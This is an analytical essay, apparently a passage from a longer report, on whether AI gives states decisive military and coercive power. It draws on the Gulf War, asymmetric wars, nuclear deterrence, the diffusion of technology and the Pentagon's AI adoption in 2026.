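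To compare 1914 with 2026, however, an index has to count the same resources in the same way, and Daniels and Chang argue that the importance of those resources changes. If compilers update the weights, they lose the comparison, but keeping them means still giving steel the weight it had in 1914. This is a small problem for trends over a decade or two. Every formula in the table of American and Chinese scores, except the one for compute, would show China gaining on the United States between 1990 and 2010.

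The weights also don't matter when one state has a larger share of every resource than another, because it ranks higher under any set of positive weights, and under a geometric mean as well. A ranking of the United States against Belgium is therefore fairly reliable. Rankings are least reliable for states with different strengths, such as the United States with its chips and China with its factories, and those are the states that people most want to rank.

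An index can at least show how much its ranking depends on the weights. In the example of the two states, A leads under about 55% of all possible combinations of weights, if each combination is equally likely. Reporting that percentage is less striking than reporting scores of 0.283 and 0.233, but more accurate.

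## Does superior capability win wars and coerce rivals?

Indices of national power are poor predictors of who wins disputes, but most count things like steel and soldiers and leave out the quality of weapons. Someone who expects AI to decide wars can reply that a large enough lead in technology makes those quantities irrelevant. The usual example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait.

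### What the Gulf War showed about technology

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. Attackers in that situation normally want three to five times the defender's numbers. The coalition barely matched Iraq in troops, tanks and artillery, yet it won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

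In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the military analyst Stephen Biddle agrees that the result was extraordinary. He calculates that fewer than one coalition soldier in 3,000 died, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. The most accurate published forecast of casualties was three times too high, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high.

But Biddle doubts that technology alone can explain this. If the newest tanks had been decisive, units without them should have suffered more. The US Marines fought in 1960s tanks without thermal sights or modern armour, yet lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its new ones. In mock battles at an Army training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the new tanks almost always lose to a highly skilled team using simulated Soviet tanks of the kind Iraq had.

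About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived six weeks of bombing, and at least 600 of those belonged to divisions that fought back. By comparison, the whole German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944.

Biddle argues that new technology let skilled attackers punish mistakes far more severely than before. Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard, piled loose sand around their vehicles when they should have dug them into the ground. The piles couldn't stop a tank shell, and on a flat desert the Americans could see where to aim from thousands of metres away. Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force that tanks were coming. After weeks of air attack, crews had learned to stay out of their vehicles, so many seem to have been in air raid shelters when the American tanks opened fire.

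To test this explanation, Biddle used a detailed computer reconstruction of one battle, called 73 Easting after a line on the map. The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses ran the battle again with one or more things changed:

| Change to the battle | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly | 5 |
| Iraqi outposts give warning | About 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and outposts give warning | Almost 50 |
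| Americans have no thermal sights or air supremacy | 40 |
| Americans arrive in a strung-out formation | More than 25 |

Correcting both Iraqi mistakes raised American losses from 2 to almost 50, or more than 70% of the force. If the effects had just added up, losses would have risen to about 5. Either mistake alone was enough to lose the battle, because it left the Americans with at least one advantage they could fully use.

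Biddle admits that a simulation is not reality, and this one covers a single battle in a sandstorm. Still, it gives some support to each side of the argument about AI. A competent defender can limit the damage from much better weapons, but has to make fewer mistakes as the weapons improve. In the simulation, Iraqis who had warning but still sat behind sand piles destroyed 39 vehicles when the Americans lacked thermal sights, and about 2 when the Americans had them. If AI gave one side a lead of several decades, very few armies might be good enough to resist it.

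AI might supply skill as well as weapons, for example by planning an attack or spotting an enemy's mistakes. The weaker side can use it too. The Republican Guard could have learned to dig deeper from even a mediocre model, or from a manual. Western armies had known how to do this for decades. Iraq's problem was that its officers did not get their units to act on this knowledge.

### How armies use what they have

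Biddle extended the argument to modern land warfare in general in his 2004 book *Military Power*. "Force employment" is his term for the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its troops and weapons. Owens (2006) explains the reasoning in *Transformation*, a review of the book. Since about 1900, weapons have been so lethal that troops who move in the open die. Armies survive by reducing their exposure. They use cover, spread out, fire to suppress the enemy, let small units act on their own initiative, and hold reserves well behind the front.

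Biddle calls this combination the modern system. An army that has mastered it is much less vulnerable to better weapons. Many armies haven't mastered it, partly for political reasons. For example, an autocrat who fears a coup may not want junior officers who are used to making their own decisions.

The book tests the theory on three campaigns that ought to suit explanations based on numbers or technology. In Operation Michael, in March 1918, German troops broke through the British lines after more than three years of trench stalemate. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, British forces failed to break out of Normandy despite having far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans facing them. The third is the Gulf War. Biddle also uses statistics and further simulations, and Owens reports that force employment did better than rival explanations in every test.

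Owens also objects that Germany lost both world wars, even though most military historians agree that its army fought better than its opponents. The Allies had more resources, and German leaders made bad strategic choices. Germany signed an armistice less than eight months after Operation Michael began. The objection doesn't refute Biddle's theory, which is about taking and holding ground, but it limits what can be inferred from the theory. An army with excellent AI could likewise win most of its battles and still lose the war to a country that has more factories or refuses to stop fighting.

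### Wars that the weaker side won

France controlled Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of 15,000. By 1954 it had nearly 200,000 troops there and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 to Vietnam and also withdrew. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) lists these defeats alongside others in Indonesia, Algeria, Cyprus, Aden, Morocco and Tunisia. In each case an industrial power had overwhelming military superiority over local fighters who could never have invaded it.

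Mack argues that the stronger side lost because it had less at stake. For the insurgents the war was total, while the great power would be just as safe if it withdrew, so it never used more than a fraction of its strength. At the peak of the ground war, the American troops in Vietnam were less than 0.25 percent of the American population, and domestic politics prevented the government from sending more. The insurgents could win without destroying the enemy's army if they made the war more burdensome than voters or rival politicians in the other country would tolerate.

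Superiority could even backfire. In the Battle of Algiers, French forces crushed the Algerian independence movement's network in the city, partly by torturing prisoners. The torture helped turn people in France against the war, and France gave up within four years.

Mack chose wars that the strong side lost, so his cases can't show how often this happens. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted both kinds. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, multiplied the size of each side's armed forces by its population. He then halved the strong side's figure, because great powers have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which

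$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{forces} \times \text{population})_{\text{strong}}}{(\text{forces} \times \text{population})_{\text{weak}}} \ge 5.$$

The weak side won nearly 30% of these wars between 1800 and 1998. Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same name shows that the weak side's share of victories rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 51% in the second half of the twentieth.

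He thinks unequal stakes can't be the whole explanation, since great powers often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed the sea route to India, and so its empire, depended on the outcome. He instead explains the results by the two sides' choice of strategy. A direct strategy targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or the bombing of civilians, targets the enemy's will to fight. The strong side won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, and the weak side won 63% of those in which they used opposite ones. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7, which gave political pressure in the stronger country time to build.

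Few of the wars involved opposite approaches. In its summary of the book, the French Ministry of Defence (2013) counts 22 such wars and 151 in which the approaches matched. The weak side therefore won about 14 of the 22 and 35 of the 151, so roughly seven in ten of its victories came in wars that the theory predicts it will lose. The theory also explains little of the rise in the weak side's share of victories. Wars of opposite approaches rose from 5.9% of the total in the first period to 22.2% in the last. At constant win rates, that would have raised the weak side's share by about 7 percentage points, but it rose by 39. Nationalism, better small arms or outside help may explain some of the rest.

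These figures measure strength by numbers of people and soldiers. They show that a large advantage in resources often isn't enough to win, but they don't test whether a technological lead is. Mack's cases come closer to testing that, because the losers were industrial countries with modern weapons.

AI might help the strong side most by making it harder for guerrillas to hide. Mao Zedong compared guerrillas to fish and the population to the sea they swim in, and Arreguín-Toft notes that one answer would be to make the sea transparent. An occupier that could track every phone and face in a country might come close to doing that. But this would not give the occupier's voters a stronger reason to stay, and mass surveillance could turn more of the population against the occupier.

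Arreguín-Toft points out that an army's forces, equipment and training "are not fungible", which fits Baldwin's view that American forces in Vietnam were suited to a different task. Software is easier to repurpose than an armoured division, but the soldiers who act on its output still have to learn to fight a different kind of war.

### Nuclear weapons

None of the insurgents could destroy a city in the stronger country. Nine states can do so with nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could defeat even them. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His argument covers AI from current systems to superintelligence.

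Fearon, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that nuclear weapons matter because they change who can hurt whom, and when. A state once had to defeat its enemy's army before it could reach the enemy's cities, but a nuclear state can destroy those cities even while its own army is losing. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not helped it make North Korea give up its nuclear programme.

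Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear states to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Suppose that getting its way is worth $V$ to a state and that nuclear war would cost it $L$. It gains by accepting a probability $r$ of war only if $(1-r)V > rL$, or

$$r < \frac{V}{V+L}.$$

If $L$ is 100, a state that values the dispute at 2 will accept a risk of up to 2%, and one that values it at 10 will accept up to 9%. The formula doesn't include the number of tanks or drones each side has. To win such a contest through AI, a state would have to reduce $L$, either by destroying the other side's weapons before launch or by intercepting them in flight.

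A disarming first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. If there are 100 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95% chance with each target. It could not rehearse the attack against the real enemy, so it would have to trust simulations that nobody could check. The defender could make the attack harder by using decoys, or by hiding weapons at sea or even in the attacker's own country.

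An attacker who hacked a rival's nuclear command systems might not need to find every target. Fearon replies that states already keep much of these systems off outside networks and could isolate them further. Any disruption to communications would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Aschenbrenner cites Israel's defence in April 2024, when it and its allies stopped about 99% of some 300 drones and missiles from Iran, as a sign of what superior technology can do. But if all of them had carried nuclear warheads, about three would still have got through. Hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably are harder to stop, and a state facing an excellent missile shield could instead smuggle in small bombs, as traffickers smuggle drugs, or release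 underwater drones near a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

### How AI might still weaken nuclear deterrence

Submarines are central to deterrence because they are hard to find, and they take decades to replace. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times as fast by 2030. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. New superconductors are one possible way to make submarines easier to find. Superconductors are used in extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, which could pick up a metal hull, but they need intense cooling. If AI found one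 that worked at higher temperatures, a navy could spread such detectors across an ocean. Nobody has confirmed a breakthrough of this kind.

If a country's submarines became detectable, it might be vulnerable for years before it could build an alternative. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in large lakes, out of reach of enemy navies. This would not help Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and has no suitable lake.

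The calculation with 100 targets also assumed that each target's chance of survival was independent of the others. But if every launcher runs the same faulty software, one hack could disable them all. The attacker still couldn't be sure whether the enemy had quietly fixed the flaw or planted it as a trap.

Even imperfect missile defence could strengthen a state's bargaining position. In the auction example, a defence that reduced the harm from nuclear war from 100 to 20 would raise the less determined state's limit from 2% to 9%, matching its opponent's. Fearon accepts that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed, and that this would be dangerous in a crisis. But he expects the other side to find new ways to protect its weapons, and doubts that many leaders would risk a strike. Much therefore depends on whether the threatened state can adapt before its rival exploits the advantage.

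Fearon's argument is most convincing for countries with large and varied nuclear arsenals, such as the United States and Russia. It is weaker for small arsenals, and it doesn't apply to the 180 or so states with no nuclear weapons. Against those states, he expects AI to make armies better at taking and holding territory, mainly through better targeting and through hacking of military systems. He guesses that defenders will gain more than attackers, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground. Armies that suspect hackers have compromised their systems may also become less willing to start complicated operations.

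He worries most that AI could help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or run propaganda campaigns that destroy trust in government. Even the country with the best AI would be exposed to both.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, adds that leaders act on what they believe a rival's AI can do. If a government wrongly concludes that its nuclear weapons are about to become useless, it may attack while it still can. A lead in AI could therefore provoke a rival it was meant to intimidate.

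### Cheaper prediction and the value of judgment

A first strike is hard partly because the attacker lacks information and can't be sure what the information it has means. The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay think these problems are common to war in general. Their 2022 paper, *Prediction and Judgment*, starts from the observation that machine learning lowers the cost of statistical prediction. According to a press release from Georgia Tech, where Lindsay teaches, a decision also requires data, judgment about what to do in light of one's goals and values, and action. Good data and judgment complement prediction, so they become more valuable as its cost falls.

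For example, suppose that a model gives a probability $p$ that a truck is carrying rockets. Destroying the rockets would bring a benefit $B$, and hitting a civilian truck by mistake would have a cost $C$. A commander should fire only if $pB > (1-p)C$, which means

$$p > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

A commander who thinks the mistake would be nine times as bad as the success would be good needs to be at least 90% sure before firing. One who thinks the two are equal needs to be only 50% sure. If the model's estimate is 80%, the first should hold fire and the second should shoot. A better model gives a more accurate $p$, but someone still has to choose $B$ and $C$. If the model assesses 5,000 trucks a day, someone has to choose those values 5,000 times or write a rule that covers every truck.

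In the paper's abstract, which Mind Matters' *Study* (2022) reprints, Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that armies that adopt AI will become more complex, because they will need more people and procedures to handle data and judgment. Enemies will also target both. An enemy with worse models can use decoys to corrupt the data, or create situations in which every choice is politically damaging. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect AI to bring uncertainty, friction within organizations and constant controversy rather than quick victories by robots.

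This argument predates AI agents that can carry out long tasks, which involve many choices along the way. An agent planning a supply route, for example, has to choose between a fast road and a safe one, which takes a small amount of judgment. So the premise that machines predict and people judge is no longer quite right.

Better planning could also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps that look attractive at first and turn bad only after several moves. If a trap takes eight moves to close, it will catch a staff that can see seven moves ahead but not one that can see nine. A small improvement in planning could then decide a campaign, as a believer in decisive advantage would expect.

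But the best evidence about agents comes from software tasks with data that nobody has falsified and answers that a computer can check. In war, the enemy falsifies the data, and there may be no agreed test of success. When Epoch AI tried models on its own office work, they did worst on the tasks that required judgment. Even with a perfect planner, somebody would have to decide how many lives a bridge was worth. Agents probably weaken Goldfarb and Lindsay's conclusion for staff officers who plan routes or allocate fuel, but much less for the people who decide what a war is for and when to end it.

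### Ukraine and Iran

The war in Ukraine has provided some of the clearest evidence of what AI adds in combat. Both sides jam the radio links between drones and their operators, so many drones lose contact just before they hit. Software that recognizes a target can guide a drone over the last stretch without a signal. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the think tank CSIS, estimated in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from between 10% and 20% to between 70% and 80%. The average number of drones needed for each hit is

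$$\frac{1}{\text{hit rate}},$$

so it falls from between five and ten to fewer than two. That would be an enormous gain, although the figures are an estimate, not the result of a controlled trial.

In June 2025, Ukraine hid drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and attacked bombers at several airfields. Ukrainian officials said that AI could guide drones that lost their signal. But the attack took more than a year and a half of secret preparation, and the drones were devastating because Russia had made the basic mistake of parking valuable aircraft in the open. The American tanks in 1991 also faced an enemy that had made a basic mistake.

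Fearon credits Ukraine's early use of drones with helping it hold back Russian advances. Drones helped Ukraine survive as an independent state, but they did not enable it to recover the roughly one-fifth of its territory that Russia still held at the end of 2025. Nobody can tell from the front line how much AI contributed to either result, because Ukraine also had Western weapons and intelligence, minefields and a population determined to resist, and Russia soon had similar drones.

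The war with Iran was much less evenly matched. The United States and Israel began bombing the country on February 28, 2026, and the American military reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said that AI tools helped his staff sift through huge amounts of data in seconds, while people made the final decisions about what to strike. His account is good evidence that AI sped up the work, but it doesn't show how many targets the same staff would have hit without AI. The campaign also relied on years of intelligence gathering and control of the air.

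The strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day and badly damaged its armed forces. President Trump had urged Iranians to take over their government. A month later the Islamic Republic was still in power, with Khamenei's son as its leader, and Iran had stopped most shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran had no nuclear weapons and far less advanced AI than its attackers. But its leaders were fighting for survival, so by Mack's argument about unequal stakes, they should have been willing to endure more than the Americans.

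Blaming AI for this result would be unfair, since nobody designed targeting software to bring down a government. Measuring what AI contributed would require a similar campaign without it, and none exists. Even with such a comparison, the number of targets hit would be a poor guide to political success. AI can help an air force finish its target list sooner, but that does not win the war if the enemy still refuses to give in.

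## Why do countries with similar technology gain different amounts of power from it?

Iraq lost so badly in 1991 partly because its officers did not get their units to use methods that other armies had known for decades. Horowitz (2018) describes a similar difference among Europe's armies in *Artificial intelligence, international competition, and the balance of power*. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia's army was the first to work out how to combine them to move large forces quickly. The other armies had to reorganize before they could do the same.

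Two countries with equally good AI models could end up with very different amounts of power. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains such differences by how technologies spread through whole economies. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, looks at how much armies have to spend and change to use them.

### Invention and diffusion

A country gains most from a general-purpose technology such as electricity when ordinary firms in many industries adopt it. As Jeffrey Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), the potential users of such a technology are in nearly every sector of the economy. Widespread adoption may come decades after the invention, and in a different country. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that general-purpose technologies don't fit a common theory of great-power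 competition. According to that theory, the country that invents a new technology and dominates the industries it creates will rise.

*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) uses factories to show why a new technology can take so long to raise productivity. A nineteenth-century factory ran all its machines from one steam engine, through shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout. These changes also required better machine tools and central power stations. Industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

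Engineers have to redesign all those factories, so Ding thinks that a country needs many competent engineers more than a few brilliant ones, and that it also needs institutions that pass knowledge between researchers and industry. In Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground*, he sums up the book by saying that robust channels for diffusion matter more than "the most brilliant Silicon Valleys".

The book applies this theory to three industrial revolutions:

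- **Britain, from the late eighteenth century:** France had excellent scientific schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair iron machinery across many industries.
- **The United States, from about 1870 to 1914:** Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts. Its engineering schools trained people to use them.
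- **The United States and Japan, in the late twentieth century:** Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many observers expected it to overtake the United States. But American firms adopted computers more widely, and American universities trained more software engineers.

Japan is the weakest of these cases. American companies also invented much of modern computing, so the case doesn't cleanly separate the effects of adoption from those of invention, and Japan's banking crisis would have slowed its economy anyway. Germany is a better test because it led in chemistry and still did not become the leading economy. But three cases are few, and the United States had other advantages over Germany, such as more land and people. All three cases also concern economic leadership, which gives a state resources but not necessarily influence over other governments.

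A simple version of Ding's theory multiplies capability by diffusion:

$$\text{effective capability} = A \times d,$$

where $A$ is the capability of a country's AI and $d$ is the share of its economy that uses it well. A leader with an $A$ of 100 and a $d$ of 20% scores 20. A follower with slightly worse models, at 80, but a $d$ of 40%, scores 32. This makes sense for productivity, which depends on millions of workplaces. It makes less sense for a task that one team can do for the whole country, such as finding a flaw in a rival's power grid, where the best available model matters more than how many dentists use it.

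### China's diffusion deficit

Ding calls it a diffusion deficit when a country is much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. His main historical example is the Soviet Union. By 1970 it spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), an essay by Ding, describes a comparison of countries in nine fields that ranked the Soviet Union best at pioneering innovations and worst at spreading them through the economy. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as good, on average, as its American or Western European counterpart. Analysts who counted satellites and scientists had expected the Soviet Union to keep rising, but its productivity growth slowed in the 1970s.

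In *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, Ding (2024) argues that analysts assessing China rely too much on its patents, papers and research spending and should give more weight to adoption. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information and communications technology, 67 places behind the United States. Its businesses were also slow to adopt digital factories, smart sensors and industrial software.

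To measure how many universities can train ordinary AI engineers, Ding counts those with at least one researcher who has published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, China had 29 such universities and the United States had 159. These figures predate ChatGPT, and the measure is an odd one for training ordinary engineers because it counts research, which Ding elsewhere calls a misleading guide to diffusion. A college can teach people to install AI in a warehouse without employing anyone who publishes at a top conference.

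Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues instead that China is ahead in deployment. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 100 million daily users, people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models over 700 million times, and China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. Ding and Graylin can both be right about the numbers, because Ding mostly uses rates and Graylin uses totals. A country with 1.4 billion people and an enormous manufacturing sector can install more robots than any other country while many of its factories have none. Rates are a better guide to an economy's productivity, but totals may matter more in a long war, which draws on all of a country's factories.

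### Which armies adopt an innovation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Horowitz argues that whether a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how much an organization has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. It covers terrorist groups as well as states:

| Innovation | Money | Organizational change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carrier warfare | High | High | Few navies adopt it, and most prefer submarines and missiles that can sink carriers |
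| Nuclear weapons | High at first, then falling | Low | Major powers adopt them first, and poorer states can follow |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopts it, but older groups such as the Provisional IRA don't |

Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its admirals had built their careers on battleships and at first wanted aircraft mainly to help battleships aim. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could attack on its own. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018, Horowitz wrote that the Chinese navy was only beginning to become competent at it after two decades of work.

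Past success can be a handicap when a new technology makes existing systems obsolete. Britain's *Dreadnought*, a battleship far better than any before it, made Britain's own large fleet out of date. Germany had fewer old ships to replace, so it could catch up more easily than before. A state with little computerized bureaucracy might gain on older powers in the same way if AI made their existing systems obsolete.

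The theory gives no single prediction for AI. Software is easy to copy, and technologies with commercial uses tend to spread quickly, so Horowitz thought in 2018 that AI might narrow the gap between armies. He also listed reasons why it might not, including the cost of compute. Ding and Dafoe are more sceptical that the gap will narrow. They argue that the gains from electricity came from hundreds of uses, such as searchlights, telephones, gun control and submarine motors, so an army could not electrify by buying one dynamo. To get all these gains, an army needs civilian engineers and suppliers who already work with the technology.

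Ding and Dafoe's best example is Russia, whose forces were the first to use electronic countermeasures in combat, in 1904. But Russia had a weak electrical industry and took until 1930 to produce as much electricity per person as Britain had in 1910. Its armed forces fell behind Britain's in using electricity. Ding and Dafoe find a different pattern in how the two countries adopted submarines, which have far fewer uses than electricity. This makes it less likely that Russia was just bad at adopting new technology in general.

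### Weeks or decades

Anthropic predicts that a government could put a new model's military abilities into the field in "weeks, not years". Ding replied in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter in May 2026, that more than ten general-purpose technologies took much longer to spread. He adds that electricity transformed armed forces over decades, mainly through communications, transport and logistics.

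Ding also disputes Anthropic's expectation that China could overtake the United States by adopting slightly worse models more quickly. China has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses are half as likely as American ones to use cloud services. Cloud adoption is a useful comparison because most firms would get advanced AI through the cloud. It is imperfect evidence about how quickly the army would adopt AI, though, because a government can order its generals to buy software more easily than it can order a million small firms to.

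The dispute matters for policy on chip exports. Ding argues that export controls slow China now but encourage it to build its own chip industry. If AI changes the balance of power by 2028, the delay may justify the controls. If the change takes ten years or more, China may have its own supply of chips by then.

One objection is that AI can do some of the work of installing AI, whereas electricity couldn't rewire a factory. A commenter on Ding's post made a related complaint, that he dismisses the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. Ding does consider it briefly, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and their main job became designing the conditions in which AI agents worked and monitoring the results. Ding argues that if three engineers at an AI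 company had to reorganize their work this much, an army will need a long time to reorganize its own.

But Anthropic and Ding are partly describing different things. An organization first has to connect AI to its data, train staff and change its procedures, which can take years. After that, it may be able to switch to a better model in days. Similarly, a factory that already had electric motors benefited from a cheaper power station without being rebuilt. A timeline of "weeks" is therefore plausible for an upgrade, but much less so for an army starting from scratch.

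The American targeting system Maven fits this distinction. In 2018, Horowitz described it as an early effort to analyse drone video, and he thought no use of AI yet counted as a military innovation. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that by the Iran campaign of 2026, American commanders were using Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize the first day's targets. Those first-day results followed at least eight years of preparation.

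### How fast AI spread in 2026

AI use has grown much faster at the Pentagon than in American businesses. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that 80,000 Pentagon staff used commercial AI tools in December 2025, and 1.5 million out of about 3.5 million did by June 2026. In May 2026, 19.5% of American businesses used AI, and 22.7% expected to be using it six months later. Among establishments with more than 250 employees, the figure was 36.1%.

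A standard model of diffusion makes the two comparable. The share of users $d$ follows an S-shaped curve,

$$d(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}},$$

where $t_0$ is the time at which half have adopted and $k$ is the speed. Going from 10% to 90% takes $4.4/k$. The Pentagon's figures imply that this would take about eight months. For American firms, it would take more than 11 years. Ding's decades look too slow for one and not far off for the other.

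Both estimates are crude because each rests on two data points, and the later figure for firms is their own forecast. Growth at the Pentagon has also slowed. Had it continued at the pace of the first half of the year, about 2.8 million people there would have been using AI by September. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a lower number, although it counts weekly users of the Pentagon's own AI platform, which is a stricter measure.

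Logging in is also a weak sign of adoption. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports a number equal to about one in seven of the Pentagon's staff. Officials' favourite example of success is a mandatory report to Congress, which they say takes five hours with AI instead of 200. That is a real saving, but it speeds up an existing task rather than reorganising the work, much like replacing a factory's steam engine with one big motor and leaving the layout unchanged. A more thorough change might be to check which of the roughly 1,400 reports are read.

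AI adoption across civilian government looks uneven. Federal agencies listed more than 3,600 current or planned uses of AI in 2025, up 70% in a year. Five large agencies accounted for over half of the reported uses in the preceding three years, while 11 small ones accounted for 2% in 2025. Rogelberg also cites a Brookings study that identifies shortages of skilled staff, risk aversion, procurement problems and low public trust as obstacles, most of which Ding and Horowitz would expect. In a separate survey, more than half of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done a job by hand.

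A January 2026 strategy requires the Pentagon to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. Kane and Chaudhry report that security approval for a single system can still take 12 to 18 months, and that no decision-maker in a mid-2026 survey had received it in under six months. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its most important AI projects. OpenAI's ChatGPT needed months of security testing before the military approved it on August 31, and only for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026) in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

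These delays can cancel a lead in models. If a country's best models are $\tau$ months ahead of a rival's, and the two armies take $D_1$ and $D_2$ months to put a new model into service, the leader's army is ahead by only

$$\tau - (D_1 - D_2).$$

If a country leads its rival in AI by six months, but its army takes 15 months to adopt a new model and the rival's takes six, the leading country's army will be three months behind. The rival's six-month delay is invented, since China doesn't publish a figure. But Graylin cites reports that the United States planned its operations in Iran with a version of Claude that was 20 months old, and he says Chinese agencies spend much less time on testing. In work not yet published, however, Ding finds that China is well behind the United States at sharing technology, facilities and staff between civilian industry and the military.

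An army could shorten the delay by testing less, but that has drawbacks too. In 2003, American Patriot batteries operating in a largely automatic mode shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In 2024 tests, the most recent with public figures, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Kane and Chaudhry argue that soldiers stop using systems they have learned not to trust. If so, testing less would slow adoption.

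The best evidence that AI can speed up its own adoption comes from software. Old programs are a major reason organizations can't adopt new technology, and rewriting them used to take years. In 2026, engineers used AI agents to do it much faster. Besides the 11-day translation of the Bun project, GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, with one engineer doing most of the supervision. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the engineer estimated the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

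So AI can remove one of the slowest steps, at least for software companies that know what their programs should do and can test whether the new version does it. A benefits agency may have a 40-year-old payment system that nobody fully understands and that has to keep paying people during the change. AI could still help it a great deal, perhaps by working out what the old code does. It would do less to speed up a security clearance, which takes most of a year, or to fix a promotion system that drives specialists away. Kyle Dotterrer, an Army researcher, writes for the Modern War Institute that officers in the Army's AI training programme are promoted less often than their peers, because they miss the standard career assignments while they study.

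The 2026 figures suggest that AI will spread faster than electricity did, and fastest in organizations that can distribute software centrally. They offer little evidence that most institutions can turn a better model into new power within weeks.

### A capability that belongs to companies

The US government doesn't own the leading American AI models, and in 2026 it learned that it could not always use them as it liked. Yet comparisons between countries usually credit the United States with everything that American companies can do.

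Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. By then, Claude was already part of military operations. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later described when defence leaders realized how indispensable the company had become. In Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026), Horowitz warned that losing access to the best technology could undermine the military's gains from using AI in combat.

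Anthropic sued the government in March over its designation as a supply chain risk (Associated Press, *Anthropic sues Trump administration seeking to undo supply chain risk designation*, 2026). In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

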